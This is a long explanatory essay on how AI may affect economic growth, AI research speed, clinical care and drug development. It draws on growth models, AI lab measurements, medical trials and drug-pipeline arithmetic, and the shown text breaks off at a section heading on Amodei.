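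He and Christopher Tonetti built a model with both the research loop and the weak links, and fitted it to US data. To estimate how much work machines had taken over, they had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and judge when each had been automated. By this measure, machines did 33 percent of tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Combining these shares with national accounts, they calculated that machines in private business had improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people had at theirs. In the computer industry, the gap was 9.5 points. They assumed that people get 0.5 percent better at their own tasks each year.

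If machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no new tasks, 87 percent of later growth in total factor productivity would not have happened. Growth therefore came mainly from machines taking over new tasks, and much less from machines getting better at tasks they already did.

Jones and Tonetti then ran the model forward from 2020 under two scenarios. One continues the pattern of private business as a whole, and the other assumes machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. These are the results from the paper's 29 March 2026 version.

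| | The past continues | Every industry like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people, points a year | 3.6 | 9.5 |
| Strength of the feedback, Φ | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Output per person in 2040, relative to trend | 3% higher | 2.4 times as high |
| Growth in output per person | 2.5% a year by 2075 | almost 10% a year by 2040 |

The figures shift a little between versions. In January, Jones and Tonetti put output at 4 percent above trend in 2040 and 19 percent above in 2060. The March version lowered the 2060 figure to 13 percent. In Jones's slides from May, growth in the fast case reaches 13 percent in 2040.

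If past trends continue, growth rises from 2 to 2.5 percent over half a century. That is less than the ordinary swings from one decade to the next, so nobody alive today may be able to tell from growth figures that anything has changed. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the long-run outcome depends on the last few tasks. Growth explodes if machines can do all of them, but eventually falls toward 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve, if people must always do some. In the slow case, though, growth looks the same in both scenarios for the next 75 years.

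In the fast case, the simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent a year. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. But US income per person has not grown at close to 4 percent a year since 2020. If the economy does switch to this path, it will do so later than the simulation assumes, so growth should also reach these levels later.

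The weakest part of the exercise is the record of past automation, which Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT estimated, the lead of machines over people in private business could be as small as 0.1 points a year instead of 3.6, and little in the model would drive faster growth. How much past growth came from automation is also uncertain. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk the two gave in February, puts the share at around half. I trust the general finding, that weak links slow an acceleration, much more than I trust any of the dates.

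### Coey's criticism

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that the January version was unlikely to persuade anyone who expects rapid growth, because nothing in its model is specific to AI. In the model, a new idea improves machines at every task, but he argues that in practice a firm held back by one step would direct its research at that step. He also objects that the model has only one stock of ideas, so it can't represent AI that improves AI faster than it improves anything else.

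The objection about bottlenecks matters only if AI makes the hard steps easier to solve than they used to be. Inventors have always had good reason to work on whatever was holding production back, and the historical data already reflect their efforts.

His doubts about the constants are more serious. Jones and Tonetti keep λ and φ at their historical values, but AI may help scientists find and combine earlier work, which would raise φ. In the slow case, a modest rise in φ from −2 to −1 would mean research had to grow only twice as fast as ideas instead of three times as fast. Φ would then rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, and growth would eventually explode instead of levelling off. The explosion could still be a long way off, since weak links delay it by about 40 years even in the fast case, where Φ is above 2.

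Coey also proposes adding "digital workers", whose numbers could grow as fast as companies invest in them. The model already lets machines replace people, so this change would matter mostly if digital workers could soon do the tasks that machines can't do now. He also suggests letting people and machines share a task. In the model, a machine either does a task or leaves it to people, but a nurse with a good AI assistant might look after more patients. If many of the tasks left to people are like that, the model understates growth.

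The March version of the paper, released 18 days after Coey's article, adds the fast simulation, which shows what happens if machines improve much faster than they have in most industries. It doesn't address Coey's points one by one, and it keeps the single stock of ideas and the same λ and φ. Coey concedes that suggesting extensions is far easier than building a model with them.

### Evidence that AI already speeds up AI research

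AI has started to speed up research inside AI companies, though by how much is uncertain. METR, the group behind the programmer experiments, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's main finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to help from AI, and was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain it.

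The estimate comes from an index that combines scores on many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores since October 2025 rose 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the tests gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other companies lowered the figure to 1.4. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

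OpenAI published figures on its own research in September and November, in two reports titled *Research acceleration* (2026). The November report estimates how often AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own) finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results.

| Type of research task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
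|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models for users. These are OpenAI's own estimates, including those of how long a person would need, but measurement error alone is unlikely to explain a doubling in seven months.

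In 2026, AI found proofs of several famous open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it in November with the company's model Claude. After a computer had checked every step, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

### Why faster AI research need not speed up the whole economy

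Most of this evidence concerns work with clear answers. A computer can check a proof line by line, and a test score shows at once whether a model has improved. It is much harder to score a choice about which problem to spend a year on.

Research also has weak links. A comment on METR researcher Thomas Kwa's post about Anthropic's figures applies the bridge-design arithmetic to AI labs. If researchers spend half their time on work other than coding, and that work can't be sped up, even infinitely fast coding would at most double their output. In September, OpenAI likewise warned that overall progress would probably not keep up with its measures of research activity, and added that people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. METR, however, found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic from speeding up further over the next year.

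Even a large speed-up in research at AI companies would directly affect only a small part of the world's research. If AI research made up a tenth of all research effort (an invented figure) and its effective effort doubled while nothing else changed, total research effort would rise by 10 percent. With Jones and Tonetti's constants, the stock of ideas would end up only about 3 percent larger. For the whole economy to grow faster, AI would also have to speed up research on batteries, crops and building methods, which requires waiting for physical experiments. In medicine, clinical trials take years even when AI finds a candidate drug quickly.

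Discoveries then have to reach production, which has weak links of its own. Anthropic could therefore be improving its models twice as fast while national productivity hardly changes.

Faster AI research still matters for growth because it could let machines do the remaining tasks sooner, an effect this arithmetic leaves out. The weak-link formula shows how much depends on when that happens.

### How far apart the forecasts are

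Projections made in 2026 for the middle of the century differ enormously. Jones and Tonetti simulated two cases, which they regard as extremes, and they expect reality to be a mix of both. The results of both simulations depend on their assumptions.

| Source | Date | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, the past continues | March 2026 | Growth of 2.5% a year by 2075 |
| Jones, every industry like computers | May 2026 | Growth of 13% a year by 2040 |
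| Bayesian Investor | July 2026 | Growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 |

The managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay expects AI to have modest effects on total growth for a decade or two (Conversable Economist, 2026). By contrast, Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that even Jones's fastest case is too slow. At 30 percent a year, an economy doubles in less than three years.

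The main disagreement is about when machines will be able to do the work that still needs people, especially physical work. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match a typical person at general labour by about 2030, and reads Jones and Tonetti's slow case as putting that in the 2040s or later. He thinks this difference explains nearly all of the gap in growth rates. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some work for at least several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 AI will outdo people at whichever of these tasks growth requires.

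He is right that the date matters more than the exact value of σ. If machines could do every task, slow human improvement would no longer hold output back, but other limits would remain. He expects energy to be one, and Conversable Economist points out that AI can't create land or natural resources. Growth of 30 percent a year would need power stations, mines and factories to expand at close to that rate, unless the economy could produce far more from each of them.

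His case for 2030 relies on AI's rapid progress on computer tasks carrying over to physical ones. He argues that robots' software can now learn well enough and that the remaining hardware problems are ordinary engineering. He may be right, but the strongest evidence of acceleration, from METR and OpenAI, comes from work done on computers. The slow progress of driverless cars is a reason for more caution. Jones notes that more than 20 years have passed since the 2005 driverless-car contest run by DARPA, a US defence research agency, and driving is a much narrower job than general labour.

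The slow case has the opposite weakness. It assumes that machines will keep gaining on people at the average pace since 1950, which is hard to reconcile with AI agents doubling their success rate on research tasks in seven months. If growth is going to rise well above 2 percent, the sign to watch for over the next few years is robots starting to do ordinary work in unfamiliar buildings at a cost employers will pay.

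## How AI changes the care patients receive now

Medicine has weak links too. When AI reads a scan correctly, it helps the patient only if a clinician or the patient acts on the result, an effective treatment exists, and the patient ends up healthier than they would have with ordinary care.

The steps after AI flags a patient can matter more than the AI's accuracy. In an invented example, 100 patients have an undiagnosed heart condition. AI flags 90 of them, doctors follow up and treat half of those, and treatment prevents one death for every 15 patients treated. Treating these 45 patients therefore prevents three deaths. If a flawless AI flagged all 100 and doctors still followed up half, treatment would prevent about 3.3 deaths. If doctors instead followed up every flag from the existing AI, treatment would prevent six. These figures overstate the AI's benefit if doctors would have found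 some of the patients without it. An accuracy test can't show whether they would have, because it compares the AI's results with the correct diagnoses, not with ordinary care.

Few medical AI products have evidence about the later steps. *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) covers 1,357 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration. Only 34 were linked to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time. Researchers had measured outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital for just three devices.

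### Breast screening, counted per 1,000 women

Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden's breast-screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard reading or to reading with AI. The software gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10 and helped radiologists spot suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest. Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and their reading workload was 44 percent lower, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses.

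The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* and reported slightly fewer interval cancers with AI.

| Per 1,000 women screened | Standard reading | With AI | Difference |
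|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 5.0 | 6.4 | +1.4 |
| Interval cancers | 1.76 | 1.55 | −0.21 |
| Total | 6.8 | 8.0 | +1.2 |
| Deaths from breast cancer | not measured | not measured | unknown |

The trial was designed to test whether AI reading was meaningfully worse on interval cancers, and it showed that it was not. It doesn't show that AI reduces them, because the true effect could be anything from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. False alarms did not increase. In each group, about 15 of every 1,000 women without cancer got a suspicious result.

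Because the trial assigned women at random, both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. If standard reading had missed 1.4 cancers per 1,000 women that were about to cause symptoms, AI should have reduced interval cancers by about that much, but it reduced them by only 0.2 per 1,000. The other 1.2 would probably have been found later, or never. Finding a cancer that would never have caused trouble is called overdiagnosis, and it harms the patient, who may have unnecessary surgery or radiotherapy.

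Nobody knows how many deaths the extra detection prevents, and a trial would have to follow women for many years to find out. A rough calculation can use two invented survival rates. If earlier treatment saved one in ten of the additional women diagnosed, AI would prevent about one death for every 7,000 women screened. If it saved one in 50, AI would prevent about one for every 36,000.

An expert position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, describes the extra cancers as a real benefit because most were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. This is encouraging but not conclusive, since some small invasive tumours also grow too slowly to cause harm. The interval cancers are better evidence. The AI group had fewer invasive ones (75 against 89) and fewer that had grown beyond two centimetres or spread further (38 against 48), though these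 numbers are small enough for chance to explain the differences. Later screening rounds should give clearer evidence, because if AI mostly found cancers early, radiologists should find fewer in the same women next time.

Better software may not reduce interval cancers much further. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. In 69 percent of cases, radiologists could see no sign of cancer even in hindsight. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared an old version of one program with a newer one. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that screening had caught, up from 87.1 percent, but the share of interval cancers given that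 score stayed at about 45 percent.

### Who receives the alert

The best evidence that AI can prevent deaths comes from a trial in Taiwan with 39 physicians and 15,965 hospital patients. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu, Tsai and colleagues, 2024) tested software that estimates a patient's risk of dying from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The software warned the doctor if the risk was higher than for 95 percent of an earlier reference group. About a tenth of emergency patients and inpatients scored that high. According to The Educated Patient, the warning asked doctors to "intensively attend to the patient's conditions".

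Within 90 days, 3.6 percent of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3 percent of those who received ordinary care. That is seven fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, although the margin of error extends almost to zero. The warning didn't name a disease, so doctors had to work out what was wrong. Nobody knows exactly how it saved lives, but flagged patients received more intensive care. If all the benefit came from the flagged tenth, the hospitals prevented one death for roughly every 14 patients flagged, which is a large effect for a text message. Lin and colleagues disclose that several of them could profit if hospitals outside Taiwan's military system use the software. A repeat by an independent team would be very valuable.

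A similar alert had no visible effect in another trial. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* tested software meant to detect hearts that pump too little blood with each beat. Doctors normally confirm the problem with an ultrasound scan of the heart. Among hospital patients, 17.1 percent of the alert group and 17.3 percent of the control group had this scan. Death rates didn't differ either, which isn't surprising since the alerts didn't lead to more scans.

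AI stethoscopes in British general practices failed at the same step. Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, randomly assigned 205 practices to receive the stethoscopes or carry on as usual. After a year, the practices with stethoscopes had diagnosed no more heart failure than the others. The trial's published protocol let clinicians decide when to use the device. The 972 who used it recorded 12,725 examinations, about one a month each, in practices with more than 700,000 registered patients. Even an excellent device used that rarely could hardly have changed the total number of diagnoses. Doctors diagnosed more heart disease in the patients they examined with it, but they may have used it mostly on patients they already suspected of having a heart problem.

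Hospitals have had more success when they assigned someone to respond. Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, reviewed nine studies of AI in live use, including the first two in this table. The third is from Perry (2026), *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality*.

| Setting | Who received the alert | Result | Randomised |
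|---|---|---|---|
| 19 US hospitals, patients getting worse on ordinary wards | Nurses working remotely, who reviewed hourly scores | 3 fewer deaths per 1,000 eligible patients | No |
| A US emergency department, 598 patients with sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) | A pharmacist, through an automatic message sent along with the warning | Antibiotics after 2.3 hours instead of 3.0, and 24.1 days alive and out of hospital in the next 28 instead of 22.5 | Yes |
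| 11 US hospitals, 23,132 high-risk patients | Rapid response teams, from scores updated every 15 minutes | Deaths fell from 23.1 to 18.6 percent | No |

Hospitals that install such a system often improve other things at the same time, so results from non-randomised studies may overstate the AI's effect. The extra staff may also have helped by themselves. Across the nine studies, Taj and colleagues found that AI consistently improved care processes, such as the time to antibiotics. Four studies reported fewer deaths, but only one, the Taiwanese ECG trial, was randomised.

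AI can help more when doctors already have an effective treatment that works better the sooner they give it. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* describes a trial of 43,234 patients in which AI that recognised heart attacks on ECGs cut the typical time to reopening the blocked artery from 96 to 82 minutes for emergency patients.

Zhang, Ding and Jing (2026), in *Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality*, report a trial of one such system with 21,603 stroke patients at 77 Chinese hospitals. Patients at hospitals with the system had fewer new strokes and other vascular events over the next three months than those at hospitals giving usual care. The system combined AI analysis of brain scans with treatment recommendations based on existing evidence, so the trial can't separate the effect of the AI from that of the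 recommendations.

### A second opinion in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer with three years of training and a year's internship. Its tool, AI Consult, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the patient's record while the clinician typed. A green mark meant no concerns, and a yellow one came with advice the clinician could ignore. A red alert interrupted the clinician, who had to acknowledge it but didn't have to change the decision.

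*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits after Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. A panel of 108 doctors, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors, which amounts to one treatment error avoided for every 14 visits. OpenAI paid for the study and helped to analyse it.

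Installing the tool wasn't enough. In the first month, clinicians who saw AI Consult's red alerts left them unresolved almost as often as colleagues for whom the tool ran invisibly. Treatment errors fell by only about 4 percent, which could have been chance. Penda's engineers found that the system was too slow and cut its average response time to under three seconds. Managers asked clinicians to write their notes during the visit, because some patients had already collected their medicine by the time a warning appeared. Respected colleagues coached the others, and each clinician saw how they ranked on resolving red alerts. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20 percent among clinicians with the tool, while it stayed at about 40 percent in the other group.

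The study's main weakness is that the doctors judged errors from written records, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can improve the ratings without improving the care. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8 percent of the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the other group. That difference could easily be due to chance, and most patients didn't answer the call.

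*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then measured patient outcomes in a randomised trial in the same network. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the control group. But the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw a clinician with AI and only 24 saw one without. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the estimated effect of AI was about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. The plausible range ran from 13 fewer to one more, so the trial didn't show a benefit.

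Experts reviewed 1,000 of the AI's red alerts and judged 92 percent of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. But clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20 percent of cases, partly in 57 percent, and not at all in 23 percent. The experts thought 72 percent of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. Unlike the earlier study, this trial added no incentives for using the tool. Newer models would probably catch problems that GPT-4o missed, but they can't help when clinicians ignore their warnings.

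There was also little room for improvement, because about 98 percent of patients did well without AI. Most of the tool's benefit may come in rare cases. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a clinical officer who credits AI Consult with helping her find a heart defect in a baby she would otherwise have sent home. A 14-day trial of this size could easily miss such benefits. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on deaths and other rare events.

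Even a small benefit would be worth four cents a patient. Patients in the AI group also spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics, although this figure excludes the cost of building and maintaining the system.

### Automation bias and loss of skill

Some clinicians ignore good advice from AI, and others follow bad advice. The tendency to trust a machine's answer over one's own judgment is called automation bias. In an experiment that Sánchez reviews, doctors reading mammograms became much less accurate when the AI's suggestions were wrong. In another, even doctors trained in the limits of AI followed its mistakes. Both studies were small or artificial, so they show that the problem exists but not how often it harms patients.

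Correcting one of these errors can make the other worse. In the Kenyan trial, about 4 percent of red alerts were at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and clinicians who obeyed every alert would have acted on those too. A clinic that rewards its staff for resolving alerts also needs someone to check whether the alerts are right. Hospitals can be slow to notice when alerts are wrong. When independent researchers tested a sepsis model that was already in use, it scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

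Doctors may also lose skills they no longer practise. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In a trial with 685 patients, AI that pointed out possible growths raised the share of patients with at least one detected adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 percent. The gain was mostly in small growths, and the trial didn't measure whether fewer people later developed cancer. In another study, doctors working without AI detected adenomas in 28.4 percent of patients before their clinics began using it routinely, and in 22.4 percent afterwards.

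That drop is large enough to take seriously, because doctors will sometimes have to work without the AI when it fails or when they change hospitals. But the study compared two periods without a control group, so a change in the patients or the doctors' workload could also explain the drop. Hospitals could test whether the AI caused it by leaving the AI off for a randomly chosen share of procedures and tracking how well doctors do without it.

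The Kenyan clinicians seem to have learned from their tool. During the first study, the share of their visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45 to 35 percent, so they were making fewer mistakes before any warning appeared. Among colleagues without the tool, the share stayed between 45 and 50 percent. One possible reason is that AI Consult gave feedback only after clinicians had written down their own view, while colonoscopy AI points to a growth as the doctor is looking for it. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

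Doctors don't necessarily benefit from having a capable AI. In a randomised trial, 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

### When patients deal with AI directly

Members of the public have a similar problem with chatbots. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and randomly assigned them to use a chatbot or their usual sources. Given the full scenarios, the chatbots named a relevant condition about 95 percent of the time. People using the same chatbots did so only about a third of the time, no better than the control group. Many left out important details or didn't take up a correct suggestion. The chatbots date from 2024, and newer ones may be better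 at asking for missing details. The participants were not ill, so the trial didn't test whether chatbots make patients healthier.

Utah has gone further and lets AI prescribe. In a pilot that began in October, an AI from the company Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). It can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Another company's AI could already renew nearly 200 common medicines in Utah, but renewing is easier because a doctor has already chosen the drug.

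The state loosens oversight of the acne pilot in stages. A physician must approve each of the first 100 prescriptions before the patient gets it. Physicians review the next 400 after patients get them, then check a weekly sample of the rest.

If reviewers find no errors in *n* cases, they can be about 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below 3/*n*. After 100 prescriptions without an error, the rate could still be as high as 3 percent, and after 500 it could be as high as 0.6 percent. A limit of 0.6 percent seems reasonable for acne creams, whose side effects are usually mild. Reviewing 500 prescriptions would not be enough for a drug that seriously harmed one patient in 10,000, because there would be only about a 5 percent chance that they included even one such case.

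The rule also assumes that reviewers catch every mistake. Automation bias makes that less likely, since a physician who has approved 90 good prescriptions in a row may barely read the next ten. The state could test for this by adding a few deliberately wrong prescriptions to the ones physicians review. To learn whether the treatment works, someone would also have to ask patients some weeks later whether their skin has improved.

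## How AI speeds the search for new treatments, and where the time goes

An early diagnosis does little for a patient whose disease has no effective treatment. Developing a new drug can cost $2.6 billion and take up to 15 years, according to an estimate cited by Bilodeau (2026) in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* Much of the cost comes from failures. Teslo points out in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials succeeds.

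### The stages of drug development

Developers usually start with a target, a molecule in the body (often a protein) that helps cause the disease. Chemists look for a compound that blocks or changes the target, then adjust it until it is potent and stable enough to test. Researchers test the compound in animals for toxic effects. In phase 1 trials, they test safety and dosing in a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers. In phase 2, they look for signs that the drug works in patients, and in phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of people. A regulator then reviews the evidence.

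| Stage | Years | Cost per drug, $ million | Share that moves on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a target | 1 | 3 | 80% |
| Making a molecule | 3 | 20 | 65% |
| Animal tests | 1 | 7 | 70% |
| Phase 1 | 1.5 | 15 | 60% |
| Phase 2 | 2.5 | 40 | 32% |
| Phase 3 | 3 | 150 | 58% |
| Approval | 1 | small | 90% |

These are round figures for a typical drug, and actual figures vary widely. The phase 3 success rate and the overall success rate of one in ten follow Teslo, and the seven years of human testing follow Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The other numbers are rough assumptions. The costs before phase 1 include the failed projects behind each drug that reaches phase 1.

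Of 100 drugs that enter phase 1, 60 go on to phase 2, 19 to phase 3, 11 to the regulator and 10 to patients. Phase 2 has the highest failure rate because it is usually the first real test of whether acting on the drug's biological target helps people with the disease. Even an approved drug can take years to reach most of the patients who need it, because insurers must agree to pay for it and doctors must start prescribing it.

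### What AI does at each stage

The best-known contribution is AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind that predicts the shape of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape determines which compounds can attach to it. Measuring one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold compares the chain with related chains from other species. If two positions tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. A neural network trained on known shapes uses these clues to predict the position of each atom and to score how reliable each part of the prediction is. AlphaFold's creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

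Knowing a protein's shape helps chemists design a molecule that fits it, but they still have to find out whether blocking the protein would help a patient. Isomorphic Labs, the company Google set up to find drugs with AI, raised $5 billion in November 2026 but has yet to begin a human trial, according to Newsroom America's summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article.

Other programs search data on genes and disease for new targets, or generate molecules and predict which will bind to a target without being toxic. These predictions let chemists make and test fewer compounds. The predictions save less time in animal tests, because harm still takes weeks or months to appear.

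During trials, AI can search medical records for patients who meet the entry rules and help choose hospitals that are likely to recruit enough of them. According to a review described in *How AI is changing the pharmaceutical industry* (Nordqvist, 2026), AI could also help researchers decide sooner whether a treatment deserves further testing. The reviewers want researchers to validate these tools before anyone relies on the promised savings.

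Paperwork is easier to speed up. Udinmwen (2026) describes one example in *Anthropic’s Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%*. If document review held up a drug for two months in total, an 89 percent cut would bring it to patients nearly eight weeks sooner. Pfizer uses AI to draft documents and summarise thousands of safety reports from 140 countries. Its chief scientific officer, Chris Boshoff, told *MIT Technology Review* that drug development "isn't solved in a day by AI".

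Bijan Salehizadeh, an investor at NaviMed Capital, expects AI to help mostly with tasks like these. He told Primack and Rychlewski (*AI is not yet driving drug development*, 2026) that the biggest costs come from running phase 2 and phase 3 trials at hundreds or thousands of sites, where staff must negotiate contracts, enrol patients and monitor the data.

### Faster discovery compared with fewer failures

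Suppose AI halves the time and cost of everything before human trials. With the figures above, that stage falls from 5 years to 2.5, and the whole process from 13 years to 10.5, a 19 percent reduction. Now suppose instead that AI doesn't change the timetable but helps companies choose better drugs, so that more pass phase 2.

| | Years to approval | Approved per 100 entering trials | Spending per approved drug |
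|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 13 | 10 | $980 million |
| Half the time and cost before trials | 10.5 | 10 | $830 million |
| Phase 2 success of 48% instead of 32% | 13 | 15 | $750 million |
| Phase 2 success of 64% instead of 32% | 13 | 20 | $630 million |

Doubling the phase 2 success rate doubles the number of new drugs and cuts spending per drug by about a third. Faster discovery makes every drug available 2.5 years sooner, which matters a great deal to people who are ill now, but it doesn't by itself increase the number of drugs approved each year. The table leaves out the cost of tying up money for a decade, so it somewhat understates the value of early savings.

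Faster discovery could also let the same scientists produce twice as many candidates. That would yield 20 approved drugs too, but companies would have to run 200 phase 1 trials instead of 100, and 120 phase 2 trials instead of 60. Doubling the phase 2 success rate requires no extra trials in either phase. Factors such as the number of willing patients and trained staff limit how many trials companies can run, so the extra candidates could end up waiting to be tested.

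### Rentosertib

The leading test of AI-designed drugs is rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, an often fatal disease that gradually scars the lungs. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* describes how Insilico used AI to identify the protein TNIK as a target and help design a molecule to block it. Insilico took about 18 months to get from the target to a molecule ready for formal animal testing. A phase 1 trial in 78 healthy people found the drug safe enough to continue testing.

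The phase 2a trial enrolled 71 patients in China. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, researchers randomly assigned them to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks, and the patients kept taking their usual medicines. The trial mainly tested safety. Side effects were rare and included liver problems, diarrhoea and low potassium. The researchers also measured how much air patients could force out of their lungs. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that this capacity rose by 98.4 millilitres in patients on 60 mg a day, the highest once-daily dose, and fell by 20.3 millilitres in patients on placebo.

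A gap of 119 millilitres would be impressive if it held up, because existing drugs mostly slow the decline. But each group had only about 18 patients. If we assume that individual changes typically varied by 180 millilitres, the true gap could be between about zero and 240. A short trial also can't show whether the benefit lasts or whether patients live longer.

Regulators expect much more evidence, as the size of a phase 3 trial shows. *ALOFT-IPF* (Johnson, 2026) reports on a trial of another company's drug for the same disease, with about 1,255 patients in three groups and results after 52 weeks. Assuming the same variation, groups of that size would narrow the margin of error to about 25 millilitres either way. The 60 mg dose worked better than placebo, but the result for the 120 mg dose was not statistically significant. Choosing the right dose can be hard even with more than a thousand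 patients, and Insilico chose among three doses using data from 71 patients.

On September 9, 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient had received a dose in its own phase 3 trial, which it calls the first for a drug driven by generative AI. Discovery took about a year and a half, ending when Insilico selected the molecule in 2021. Phase 3, the last stage of testing, began more than five years later. If the new trial also follows patients for a year, and recruitment takes at least as long, results are unlikely before late 2028.

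### Success rates so far

No drug for which AI both found the target and designed the molecule has completed phase 3, so none has reached patients by the normal route. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) reports that 21 of 24 molecules succeeded in phase 1, a rate of 88 percent, which is well above the usual one. In phase 2, 4 of 10 succeeded. That 40 percent rate is close to normal, but with only ten drugs the true rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent.

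That pattern makes sense if AI has become good at designing safe molecules that behave predictably in the body, but not yet at predicting which targets matter in a disease. Bilodeau also reports that AI drugs do better in phase 1 but may lose the advantage later. If later success rates stayed the same, a phase 1 success rate of 88 percent would still raise the number of approved drugs from 10 to about 15 per 100. Spending per approved drug would fall to about $830 million. It would fall further if the same increase in approvals came from better phase 2 results, because companies would then pay to test far fewer ineffective drugs in patients.

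A paper in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, which Primack and Rychlewski summarise, calls AI's clinical impact so far "disappointingly limited". Investors have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade, but very few of the resulting medicines have moved beyond phase 2. In one early setback, Verge Genomics' AI-identified drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, never got past an early trial.

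AI has had more success at a narrower job. Merck and Moderna use it to choose which features of a patient's tumour to target with a personalised treatment, which they give alongside an existing cancer drug. The companies have announced that their phase 3 trial met its goals for survival without the cancer returning. This is good evidence that AI can contribute to a useful treatment, but not much evidence about whether it can find new drugs for other diseases.

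### Amodei's case for a century of progress in a decade

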